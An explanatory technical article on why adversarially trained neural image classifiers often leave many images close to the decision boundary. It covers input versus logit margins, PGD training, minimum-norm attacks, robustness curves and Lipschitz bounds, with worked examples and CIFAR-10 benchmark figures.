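# Why adversarially robust training can leave small decision margins in neural classifiers

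## Margins, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as cats and trucks. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using labelled examples. Someone who knows the weights can often make the network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the network on the worst alterations it can find up to a fixed size, called the perturbation budget.

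Many images end up close to the decision boundary of an adversarially trained network, although the training should keep them well away from it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a step of adversarial training moved the boundary closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images whose distance to it was within the perturbation budget.

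### Scores, boundaries and distances

Much of the research on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal.

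There are two ways to say how far a picture is from a wrong answer. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, a quantity at the network's output. The input margin is a distance between pictures: the length of the smallest perturbation that makes a correctly classified input wrong. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write it as

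$$d(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_y(x+\delta),$$

where $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct class, $\delta$ the perturbation and $f_j$ the logit of class $j$. An input that the network already misclassifies has margin zero. "Margin" on its own means the input margin from here on; a larger logit margin does not guarantee a larger one.

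The length of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and a perturbation raises all 3,072 of them by 0.03, its l-infinity length is 0.03 but its l2 length is about 1.66. A perturbation that changes a single value by 0.5 has length 0.5 in both norms, so the first perturbation is much smaller in l-infinity but much larger in l2. Because the choice of norm can change which perturbation is larger, a margin is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

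### The margin of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the margin has an exact formula, and most of the approximations for neural networks start from it. Take two classes and a single score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, positive for one class and negative for the other. (This score is the difference between the two logits.) A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w\cdot\delta=-s(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given length can do:

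$$|w\cdot\delta|\ \le\ \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The norm with index $q$ is the dual of the norm with index $p$. The l2 norm is its own dual, while the dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute values. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore have length at least $|s(x)|/\|w\|_q$. A suitably aimed one has exactly that length, so

$$d(x)=\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

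For example, if $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the point $(2,1)$ has a score of $6+4-5=5$. The l2 norm of $w$ is 5, so the l2 margin is 1, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is $(-0.6,-0.8)$, in the direction opposite to $w$. The l1 norm of $w$ is 7, so the l-infinity margin is $5/7$, about 0.71, and the corresponding perturbation lowers both coordinates by that amount. Doubling $w$ and $b$ would double the score but leave both margins unchanged.

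With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each rival class, with $w$ replaced by the difference between the weights of the predicted class and the rival. The margin is the smallest of the results. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give this form of the formula in *DeepFool*. The support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, uses the same expression. It enlarges the smallest margin by minimizing $\|w\|$ while keeping the scores of the training points above a fixed level. No comparable formula exists for deep networks. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, call an analytic expression for their margins very challenging to derive, if not impossible, because the layers make the score such a complicated function of the input.

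### The objective and one training step

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on the unperturbed examples small, the loss being a number that measures how bad an answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

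Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $L$ the loss, $\varepsilon$ the budget and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over examples. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that attack. The formula does not include the margin. It covers only perturbations up to $\varepsilon$, which is the same for every picture.

The obvious loss would be the error count: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods, which follow the slope of the loss, cannot use it, because a tiny change of the weights almost never changes the count and the slope is therefore zero. The (negative) logit margin has a slope, but Ding and colleagues found its gradients unstable in practice. They jump when one rival class overtakes another, and they ignore all but two of the scores. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

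$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\,f_j-f_y}\Big),$$

which is smooth and depends on every logit. It is at least $\log 2$ whenever the answer is wrong, so a low average cross-entropy forces a low error rate. It also stays above zero for right answers, which means that training goes on pushing at examples the network already gets right.

A training step begins with the attack. PGD, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the budget around the picture and repeats the update

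$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. Under an l-infinity budget, each value may change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. After the last step, the attacked picture replaces the original, and an ordinary gradient step changes the weights to lower the loss on it.

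The linear classifier above can be adversarially trained on the point $(2,1)$ with an l-infinity budget of 0.5. The worst perturbation lowers both coordinates by 0.5, to $(1.5,0.5)$, which reduces the score from 5 to 1.5 and raises cross-entropy from 0.007 to 0.20. A gradient step on the weights at the attacked point, with learning rate 1, changes $w$ to about $(3.27,4.09)$ and $b$ to about $-4.82$. The l-infinity margin of the original point grows from 0.71 to 0.79. Training on the error count at the attacked point would have produced no update, because the point was already classified correctly. Cross-entropy at the original point would have produced an update about a twentieth as large. This example has only one point, but a network must classify all its training images with the same weights, so an update that increases the margin of one image can move the boundary towards another.

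Adversarial training computes the weight update at the attacked picture as if the attack were fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for the usual networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They instead offer empirical evidence that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training and that 100,000 restarts of PGD around a picture ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers. Their network classified 87.3% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unperturbed pictures after standard training.

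### Why the budget is usually 8/255

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. The budget is this small because a perturbation should be too faint to see and should leave the picture's true class unchanged; otherwise there would be no reason to require the network to keep its answer. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judges that perturbations of CIFAR-10 pictures become visible beyond about 16 levels and that a person no longer recognises the class beyond about 30, both well above eight. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier can withstand.

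None of this is a reason to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. Researchers keep using 8/255 largely because they need to compare results. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built the field's main public leaderboard on thresholds already established in the literature: 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *SORA* (2026) adopts 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work used it, but drops to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, where larger changes risk altering the true label. Ding and colleagues call the choice of budget arbitrary in general and cite experiments in which people could see perturbations that the usual budgets were supposed to hide. They also object to using a single budget for all images, since some are more ambiguous than others. This matters for the study of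 margins because the budget is a convention about human eyesight and does not measure how far apart the classes lie around any particular image.

### How researchers measure margins

Computing the exact margin of a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Researchers can instead attack the network by searching for a perturbation that changes its answer. The length of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the margin. If an attack finds one of length 0.04, the margin is at most 0.04, and it may be smaller because the search could have missed a shorter perturbation. A failed attack does not establish any bound on the margin.

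PGD works inside a fixed budget, so a single run can show only that a margin is no larger than that budget. Minimum-norm attacks look for the closest misclassified point instead, which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe as the harder problem, because a simple projection can enforce a limit on length but not a wrong answer. Three such attacks recur in this literature:

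- **DeepFool** replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, applies the linear margin formula to find the nearest boundary, moves there and repeats until the answer changes. It is fast but greedy, and its inventors do not guarantee that it finds the shortest perturbation.
- **DDN**, the attack of Rony and colleagues, keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original picture. It shrinks the sphere by a small factor whenever the current point fools the network and enlarges it whenever the point does not, turning the perturbation towards higher loss as it goes.
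- **FAB**, from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, also uses linear approximations, but pulls each step back towards the original picture. After crossing the boundary it retreats a tenth of the way and searches again.

The choice of attack changes the margin that a study reports. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's l2 norm. A cruder single-step method needed 12%, which would have suggested margins five times as large. DeepFool in turn looks weak beside later attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations under the same limit on computation. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the others. For l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN scored 92.9% and the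 better of two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6%. Two implementations of the same l2 attack scored 95.9% and 36.2% on ImageNet, apparently because they maximised different losses.

Some attack failures are much worse than that. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with a special loss and no adversarial training. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network classified 90.2% of images correctly under PGD but only 0.3% under FAB. Its logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanished numerically, leaving PGD without a direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a million and increasing the step size reduced accuracy under PGD to 2.5%, although the rescaling did not change the decision boundary.

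When attacks work properly, they can estimate the margins of small networks closely. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used networks small enough (roughly 2,000 to 80,000 weights) for an exact solver. For each of more than 2,000 pictures per dataset, they took the shortest perturbation found by any of seven methods. On average it was about 2% longer than the true l-infinity margin on CIFAR-10 and about 4% longer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These averages leave out the 12% to 16% of examples for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum, and those may well be the harder ones. The networks in practical use are also far larger, with no exact answer to compare against. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that the results of AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard,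 come with no indication of how far they lie from the worst case.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some length changes the answer, so it gives a lower bound on the margin. The simplest kind uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If the logit margin can fall by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a picture with logit margin $m$ has an input margin of at least $m/K$. For a linear classifier, $K$ is exactly $\|w\|_q$ and the bound equals the true margin. For a deep network, a provable $K$ is usually far larger than the rate of change near any given picture, so the bound is correspondingly small. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their leaderboard because they often underestimate robustness significantly, especially when the network was not trained with the certification method.

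Most published margins of deep networks therefore come from attacks, which overestimate the true margins by an amount nobody knows exactly. When an attack finds that an image is close to the decision boundary, the image is at least that close, so weak attacks cannot explain the small margins discussed here. However, weak attacks can make a training method appear to have enlarged margins when it has only made the nearest misclassified input harder to find.

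## What robustness at a budget says about margins

Results for adversarially trained networks usually come as two percentages, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at a single budget. The difference between them is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly but with margins within the budget. Robust accuracy at many budgets gives the whole distribution of margins.

### From margins to a score

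A classifier is robust at an image, for a budget $\varepsilon$, if it gives the right answer under every perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ or less. This is the case exactly when the image's margin $d$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. (Ties count as wrong answers, so a margin equal to the budget is not enough.) The adversarial error is the share of images at which the classifier is not robust:

$$P(d\le\varepsilon)=P(d=0)+P(0<d\le\varepsilon).$$

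The first term on the right is the ordinary error on unperturbed images, since a misclassified image has margin zero. The second term is the share of images classified correctly but within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy therefore classifies 30% of its images correctly with a margin of at most $\varepsilon$.

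Robust accuracy depends only on which side of $\varepsilon$ each margin falls. Suppose that the budget is 0.03 and that two classifiers, A and B, face the same four images:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 0.031, 0.031, 0.031, 0.031 | 0.029, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.03 | 100% | 75% |
| Smallest margin | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Average margin | 0.031 | 0.157 |

A has the higher robust accuracy, although B's margins are five times as large on average. A's whole advantage comes from one image, on which the two margins differ by 0.002. At a budget of 0.032, A would fail on every image and B would still score 75%. At the original budget, A's score would stay the same if all its margins grew to 0.2, and B's would stay the same if its smallest margin shrank to 0.001. (Cross-entropy, unlike the score, does go on rewarding larger logit margins at images that are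 already robust.)

The smallest margin, which the support vector machine enlarges, is also larger for A. It is little use for comparing neural networks on test images, because a single misclassified image makes it zero. The average margin is larger for B, but it doesn't show that one of B's images is about seven times closer to the boundary than the others.

### The robustness curve

Plotting robust accuracy against the budget avoids choosing a single $\varepsilon$. The height of the curve at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with margins above $\varepsilon$. The curve therefore starts at clean accuracy, and its drop between two budgets is the share of images whose margins lie between them. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves as a replacement for scores at one budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends extending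 the curve until accuracy reaches zero. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve at once, because it finds a perturbation length for each image and the tester only has to sort these lengths. PGD needs a new run for each budget, or a search over budgets for each image.

The area under the curve is the average margin, with misclassified images counted as zero:

$$\int_0^\infty P(d>\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}[d].$$

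Classifier B's curve is at 100% up to 0.029 and at 75% from there to 0.2, so the area under it is $0.029+0.75\times0.171$, or 0.157. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by this area, which they estimate with a set of minimum-norm attacks, so they do not need a reference budget.

The curves of A and B cross at 0.031, so the better classifier depends on the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that such curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets that share no budget, they construct data and two classifiers, the first of which has the lower adversarial error at every budget on one list and the higher error at every budget on the other.

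Error curves also cross in practice. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks. At a budget of 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an adversarial error of 38%, against 43% for a network trained with a provable defence. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had the higher error, 68% against 57%. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences under l2 attacks, and 17 moved at least five places in the ranking when the budget rose above the usual 0.5.

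Risse and colleagues also found curves that hint at a classifier like A. For networks that combine adversarial training with a penalty on small margins, the curve changed slope at about the training budget of 0.1 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget, in which training moves the boundary just past the threshold and achieves a low adversarial error without making the network much more robust.

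### The margins of a network trained at 8/255

Ding and colleagues published robustness results at enough budgets to reconstruct the margins of an ordinary adversarially trained network from that period. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and tested it at eight budgets. At each budget they ran 320 attacks per image, ten on the network itself and the rest transferred from 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed.

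| Budget | Robust accuracy | Share of images with margins between the previous budget and this one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.14% | 14.86% (misclassified, margin zero) |
| 4/255 | 67.73% | 17.41% |
| 8/255 | 46.47% | 21.26% |
| 12/255 | 26.63% | 19.84% |
| 16/255 | 12.33% | 14.30% |
| 20/255 | 4.69% | 7.64% |
| 24/255 | 1.56% | 3.13% |
| 28/255 | 0.62% | 0.94% |
| 32/255 | 0.22% | 0.40% |

The network classified 38.67% of the test images correctly but with margins within its own training budget, which is the sum of the two bands between 0 and 8/255. These images make up 45% of all those it got right. The true share may be higher, since attacks overestimate margins. The same study tested another network, trained with the method that Ding and colleagues proposed, and the stronger AutoAttack lowered its score from 47.18% to 41.44%. This moved nearly 6% of the test images from outside the budget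 to inside it.

The margins spread smoothly from zero to about 20/255, with no obvious cluster just beyond 8/255 like the one we would see if the network resembled classifier A. Bands this wide could hide a narrow peak, though. If the points of the curve are joined with straight lines, the area under it is about 8.1/255, so the average margin is almost exactly the training budget. More than half the images, counting the misclassified ones, have margins at or below that budget.

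The same study includes a network trained at 16/255. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 46.09%, almost the same as that of the network trained at 8/255, so a benchmark at that budget would not separate the two, even though their margins are quite different. The network trained at 16/255 misclassified 31.14% of unperturbed images, about twice as many as the other network, and 22.73% of its images had margins above 16/255, also nearly twice as many. Its average margin was somewhat larger, at about 8.8/255. It did worse relative to its own training budget, because 46% of the test images were correctly classified but had margins of 16/255 or less.

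### The best networks in 2026

The network trained at 8/255 is several years old, and the best scores have risen a great deal since then, though not much recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest network on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024. For each network, RobustBench reports accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack that outside researchers have found.

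The best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 by that second measure comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, and RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 93.68% and its robust accuracy as 73.71%. The difference, 19.97%, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly but with margins within the budget. The same subtraction gives 43.10% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 94.78% for a network with standard training, whose robust accuracy is zero. Adversarial training therefore removes most of the very small margins, and the best current network has less than half as many as the original network of Mądry and colleagues.

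Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which is slightly below the original network's. The table shows the same division of test images for leading networks on other datasets and at other budgets. The figures for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, come from RobustBench, and those for l2 and ImageNet come from Bunzel.

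| Data and budget | Misclassified | Correct, margin within the budget | Margin beyond the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 6.32% | 19.97% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 4.49% | 8.23% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 24.78% | 32.56% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 21.20% | 16.68% | 62.12% |

The l2 and ImageNet rows describe MeanSparse networks tested only with AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might move some images from the last column to the one before it. The ImageNet row is probably not the best result, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported an l-infinity robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous record, after training on a dataset of about a billion images.

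The rows are hard to compare because the budgets and norms differ. A smaller share of images have margins within the budget on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet budget is half as large. Two percentages also don't show where the margins lie inside each group. The scores would be the same whether the 19.97% of CIFAR-10 images had margins of 7/255 or 1/255.

### Small compared with what?

A margin of 10/255 is large enough to pass the usual CIFAR-10 robustness test, but whether it is otherwise large depends on what it is compared with.

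If a margin counts as small when it is no larger than the budget, the number of small margins depends on which budget the tester chooses. For the network that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255, the share of images with positive margins no larger than the budget is 17% at a budget of 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 73% at 16/255, even though the network and its decision boundary are the same in all three cases. The training budget is still the natural threshold for judging whether adversarial training has achieved its aim, which is to make the network robust up to exactly that distance.

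The distance between images with different labels gives a scale for judging the budget that does not depend on the tester. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The smallest l-infinity distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Both are about seven times the budget of 0.031.

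If a boundary separates two images, at least one of them has a margin of at most half the distance between them. Yang and colleagues call classes $r$-separated if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and they prove that some classifier then gives every image a margin of at least $r$. This classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to any other class is at least $2r$. By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by less than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$. The distance to class $y$ therefore stays below $r$ and the others stay above it, so the classifier still chooses $y$.

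For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. Almost all the margins of the network trained at 8/255 are small by this standard, since only 0.62% of its test images had margins above 28/255. A margin of 10/255 is little more than a third of what the separation would allow.

This yardstick is also imperfect because it depends on the closest pair in a finite sample, and adding examples can reduce that distance but not increase it. Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.212 in the full training set of 50,000. A few bad examples can also determine the result. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found one image that appears twice with different labels, which makes the smallest distance zero. After they removed three of the 73,257 examples (both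 copies and one very noisy image), the distance was 0.094. A sample may also fail to reveal that the classes overlap, in which case no classifier can give every image a large margin.

The proof also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, whereas training supplies only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which this difference matters. In each problem, the sign of a single coordinate gives the label, and a linear classifier can learn that rule and reach 100% test accuracy. A complicated function of the signs of the other coordinates also gives the label, and a classifier that used this function would withstand any perturbation smaller than 1. Every problem in the family therefore has a perfectly robust classifier, but so many such functions are possible that the right one is hard to learn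 from examples. Similarly, the separation of CIFAR-10 shows that larger margins are possible on the known images, but not whether any training method could produce them on new ones.

Distances between classes also vary widely between datasets. In the German Traffic Signs dataset, Risse and colleagues found two signs of different classes only 0.07 apart in l-infinity. Half of that is 0.035, barely more than the budget of 8/255, so a margin equal to the budget uses nearly all the available room. For MNIST the smallest distance was 0.88, which leaves room for margins of 0.44. The conflict between accuracy and robustness must begin at half the distance between the closest images of different classes, because the point midway between them can have only one label. Risse and colleagues instead place it at the full distance, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

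A third yardstick is human perception, which neither the budget nor the separation reflects. By this yardstick, a margin is too small if a person can still clearly recognise the true class after a perturbation that crosses the boundary. The budget of 8/255 is meant to allow only perturbations that leave the true class clear. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption by showing people images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would give the original label to only about 90% of attacked test images, because the attack had altered the other 10% so much that the label no longer fitted.

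The experiment was small, but if its estimate is right, up to half of the images in the 19.97% may lie close to where people would also draw a boundary. A network with larger margins there would misclassify images that people see as having crossed it. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, formulas that extrapolate robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. The predicted accuracy also levels off near 90%. According to the formulas, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for their best network.

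The result seems to contradict the judgement in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* that people can recognise the class up to about 30 levels. The type of perturbation probably explains much of the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial images fooled people more easily if the attacked network was robust. Perturbations of the same length can add faint noise to one image and change a shape in another, so no single length marks the point at which a person would change their answer.

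A classifier whose margins exceed the budget can still place its boundaries where people would not. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers placed in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any choice. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust accuracy at 4/255 does not constrain how a classifier labels such pictures, because it tests only small changes to the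 photographs in the test set.

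## Distance in the input and confidence in the output

Research on adversarial training includes the claim that the training leaves images close to the decision boundary and the claim that it leaves the network less confident. These are easy to confuse because a network is undecided between two classes on the boundary itself. But the first claim is about the input margin, a distance between images, and the second is about the logit margin, a difference between scores. A network can be unsure about an image far from the boundary or almost certain about one very near it.

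### The Lipschitz bound

The simplest certificate divides the logit margin by a limit $K$ on how fast it can change. This limit only has to hold near the image. For an image $x$ of class $y$, let $g(z)=f_y(z)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(z)$ be the logit margin at any nearby input $z$, and let $m=g(x)$ be positive. The local Lipschitz constant $K$ within a radius $R$ of $x$ is the smallest number for which

$$|g(u)-g(v)|\le K\,\|u-v\|$$

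holds for all inputs $u$ and $v$ in that ball. It is the steepest rate at which the logit margin changes anywhere near the image.

Let $x'$ be the closest point on the boundary, at distance $d$. The logit margin there is zero. If $x'$ lies inside the ball, then $m=g(x)-g(x')\le Kd$, and so

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{m}{K}.$$

If $x'$ lies outside the ball, $d$ is larger than $R$. The input margin is therefore at least the smaller of $m/K$ and $R$. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) credits Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) with a version of this bound for neural networks, and *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a version with a local constant.

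Suppose the input is a single number, $x=1$, and two networks each choose between two classes. The first has a logit margin of $100(x-0.9)$, which is 10 at this input, and the second has a logit margin of $2x$, which is 2. Softmax, the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of 99.995% in the first network and 88% in the second. But the first network's decision boundary is at $x=0.9$, which is 0.1 away from the input, while the second's is at $x=0$, which is 1 away. The more confident network's boundary is ten times closer because its logit margin is five times as large but falls fifty times as fast as $x$ decreases.

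Adversarial training would favour the second network. An attacker who can move $x$ by 0.2 can reduce the first network's logit margin to −10 and the second's to 1.6, which gives cross-entropy losses of about 10 and 0.18. A network can therefore have a larger input margin even though it is less confident.

The bound is exact in this example because the slopes are constant. In general $d=m/s$, where $s$ is the average rate at which the logit margin falls along the straight line from the image to the nearest boundary point. The bound replaces $s$ with the steepest rate in the neighbourhood, which may be much larger. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical bounds on a global constant, which covers all possible inputs, as vacuous for standard pretrained networks.

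They estimate a local constant from pairs of nearby points instead. But a few points can miss the steepest slope, and an estimate that is too small guarantees nothing. On a CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.1, one of their estimates was large enough to support the guarantee for about three quarters of successful attacks.

Limiting the slope seems to help in practice. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two simple CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy, one with a constrained Lipschitz constant. Fooling the constrained network took larger l2 perturbations, and its confidence fell more gradually as the perturbations grew.

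### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes a network's confidence without moving its boundary, because the highest logit at each input stays the highest. The logit margin $m$ and the Lipschitz constant $K$ grow by the same factor, so $m/K$ doesn't change. Multiplying the second network's logits by 50 makes its logit margin $100x$. At $x=1$ it is now ten times as confident as the first network, measured in logits, but its boundary is still at 0.

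Liu and Chan (2022) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* that once a network classifies an image correctly, training can reduce the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the weights while the decision boundary stays close to the image. In a simple network without normalisation layers, larger weights in any layer can have this effect. In a residual network, which adds each block's input to its output, training can do this by enlarging the final layer's weights.

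Adversarial training limits the benefit of larger logits when some attacked images remain misclassified. Suppose that, under attack, nine images have a logit margin of 2 and a tenth has a logit margin of −2. Larger logits reduce the loss on the nine but increase it on the tenth. The average loss is lowest when the logits are about 1.1 times their original size, where the network gives its chosen class a probability of 90%, matching its accuracy under attack. If all ten margins were positive, larger logits would always reduce the loss. A larger perturbation budget usually leaves more training images misclassified under attack, so it can lower confidence simply by reducing the scale of the logits.

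To remove the effect of scale, Liu and Chan divide each difference between logits by the l2 length of its gradient:

$$\tilde m(x)=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)\|_2}.$$

The effective margin is the linear margin formula applied to the network's linear approximation at the image. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space, so the effective margin equals the true l2 margin if the nearest boundary point lies in the same region as the image. Otherwise it is an estimate that can be too large or too small.

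Liu and Chan measured effective margins in a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. With the same weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the average on test images was 0.30 after standard training and 1.09 after adversarial training. Their plots include only correctly classified images. If the averages do too, some of the gain could come from excluding more of the difficult images, because clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 60.3%. Counting misclassified images as zero would still give about 0.25 and 0.66, so by this measure adversarial training enlarged the margins considerably.

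Weight decay alone did much less. Increasing it tenfold in standard training raised the average effective margin from 0.30 to 0.41, but reduced clean accuracy to 55.8%. Liu and Chan also penalised the squared lengths of the logit gradients directly. In standard training, this raised the average effective margin to 0.70 and accuracy under PGD from 0.7% to 16.4%, half the PGD accuracy that adversarial training achieved. Adding the penalty to adversarial training left the effective margin almost unchanged, at 1.08, and raised accuracy under PGD by about one percentage point.

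### Confidence at larger training budgets

*Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) gives detailed evidence that adversarial training lowers confidence. Wen, Li and Jia trained a 56-layer residual network (ResNet-56) on CIFAR-10 using a ten-step PGD attack with l-infinity budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. As the budget increased, the logit margins of the test images became more concentrated around zero. The same happened on CIFAR-100, though less clearly.

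Wen and colleagues trace this to the network's weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The more these values vary, the more the stretching of a perturbation depends on its direction. Between strength 4 and strength 16, the standard deviation of the singular values fell by an average of 0.12 in about 41 layers and rose by an average of 0.03 in about 14. The standard deviation was around 1 in most layers, so the typical reduction was roughly a tenth.

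They argue that a narrower spread makes each layer respond more evenly to changes in every direction. This prevents sudden changes in the prediction, but it also brings the outputs for different images closer together. They conjecture that the network cannot distinguish the changes an attacker makes from the differences between classes, so it smooths out both.

The spread of the singular values alone cannot show that networks trained at higher strengths respond less to the same perturbation, because a matrix whose singular values all equal 10 has no spread but magnifies every perturbation tenfold. The loss under attack is more direct evidence. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the test loss changed by an average of 0.134 for the network trained at strength 4, 0.101 at strength 8 and 0.089 at strength 16.

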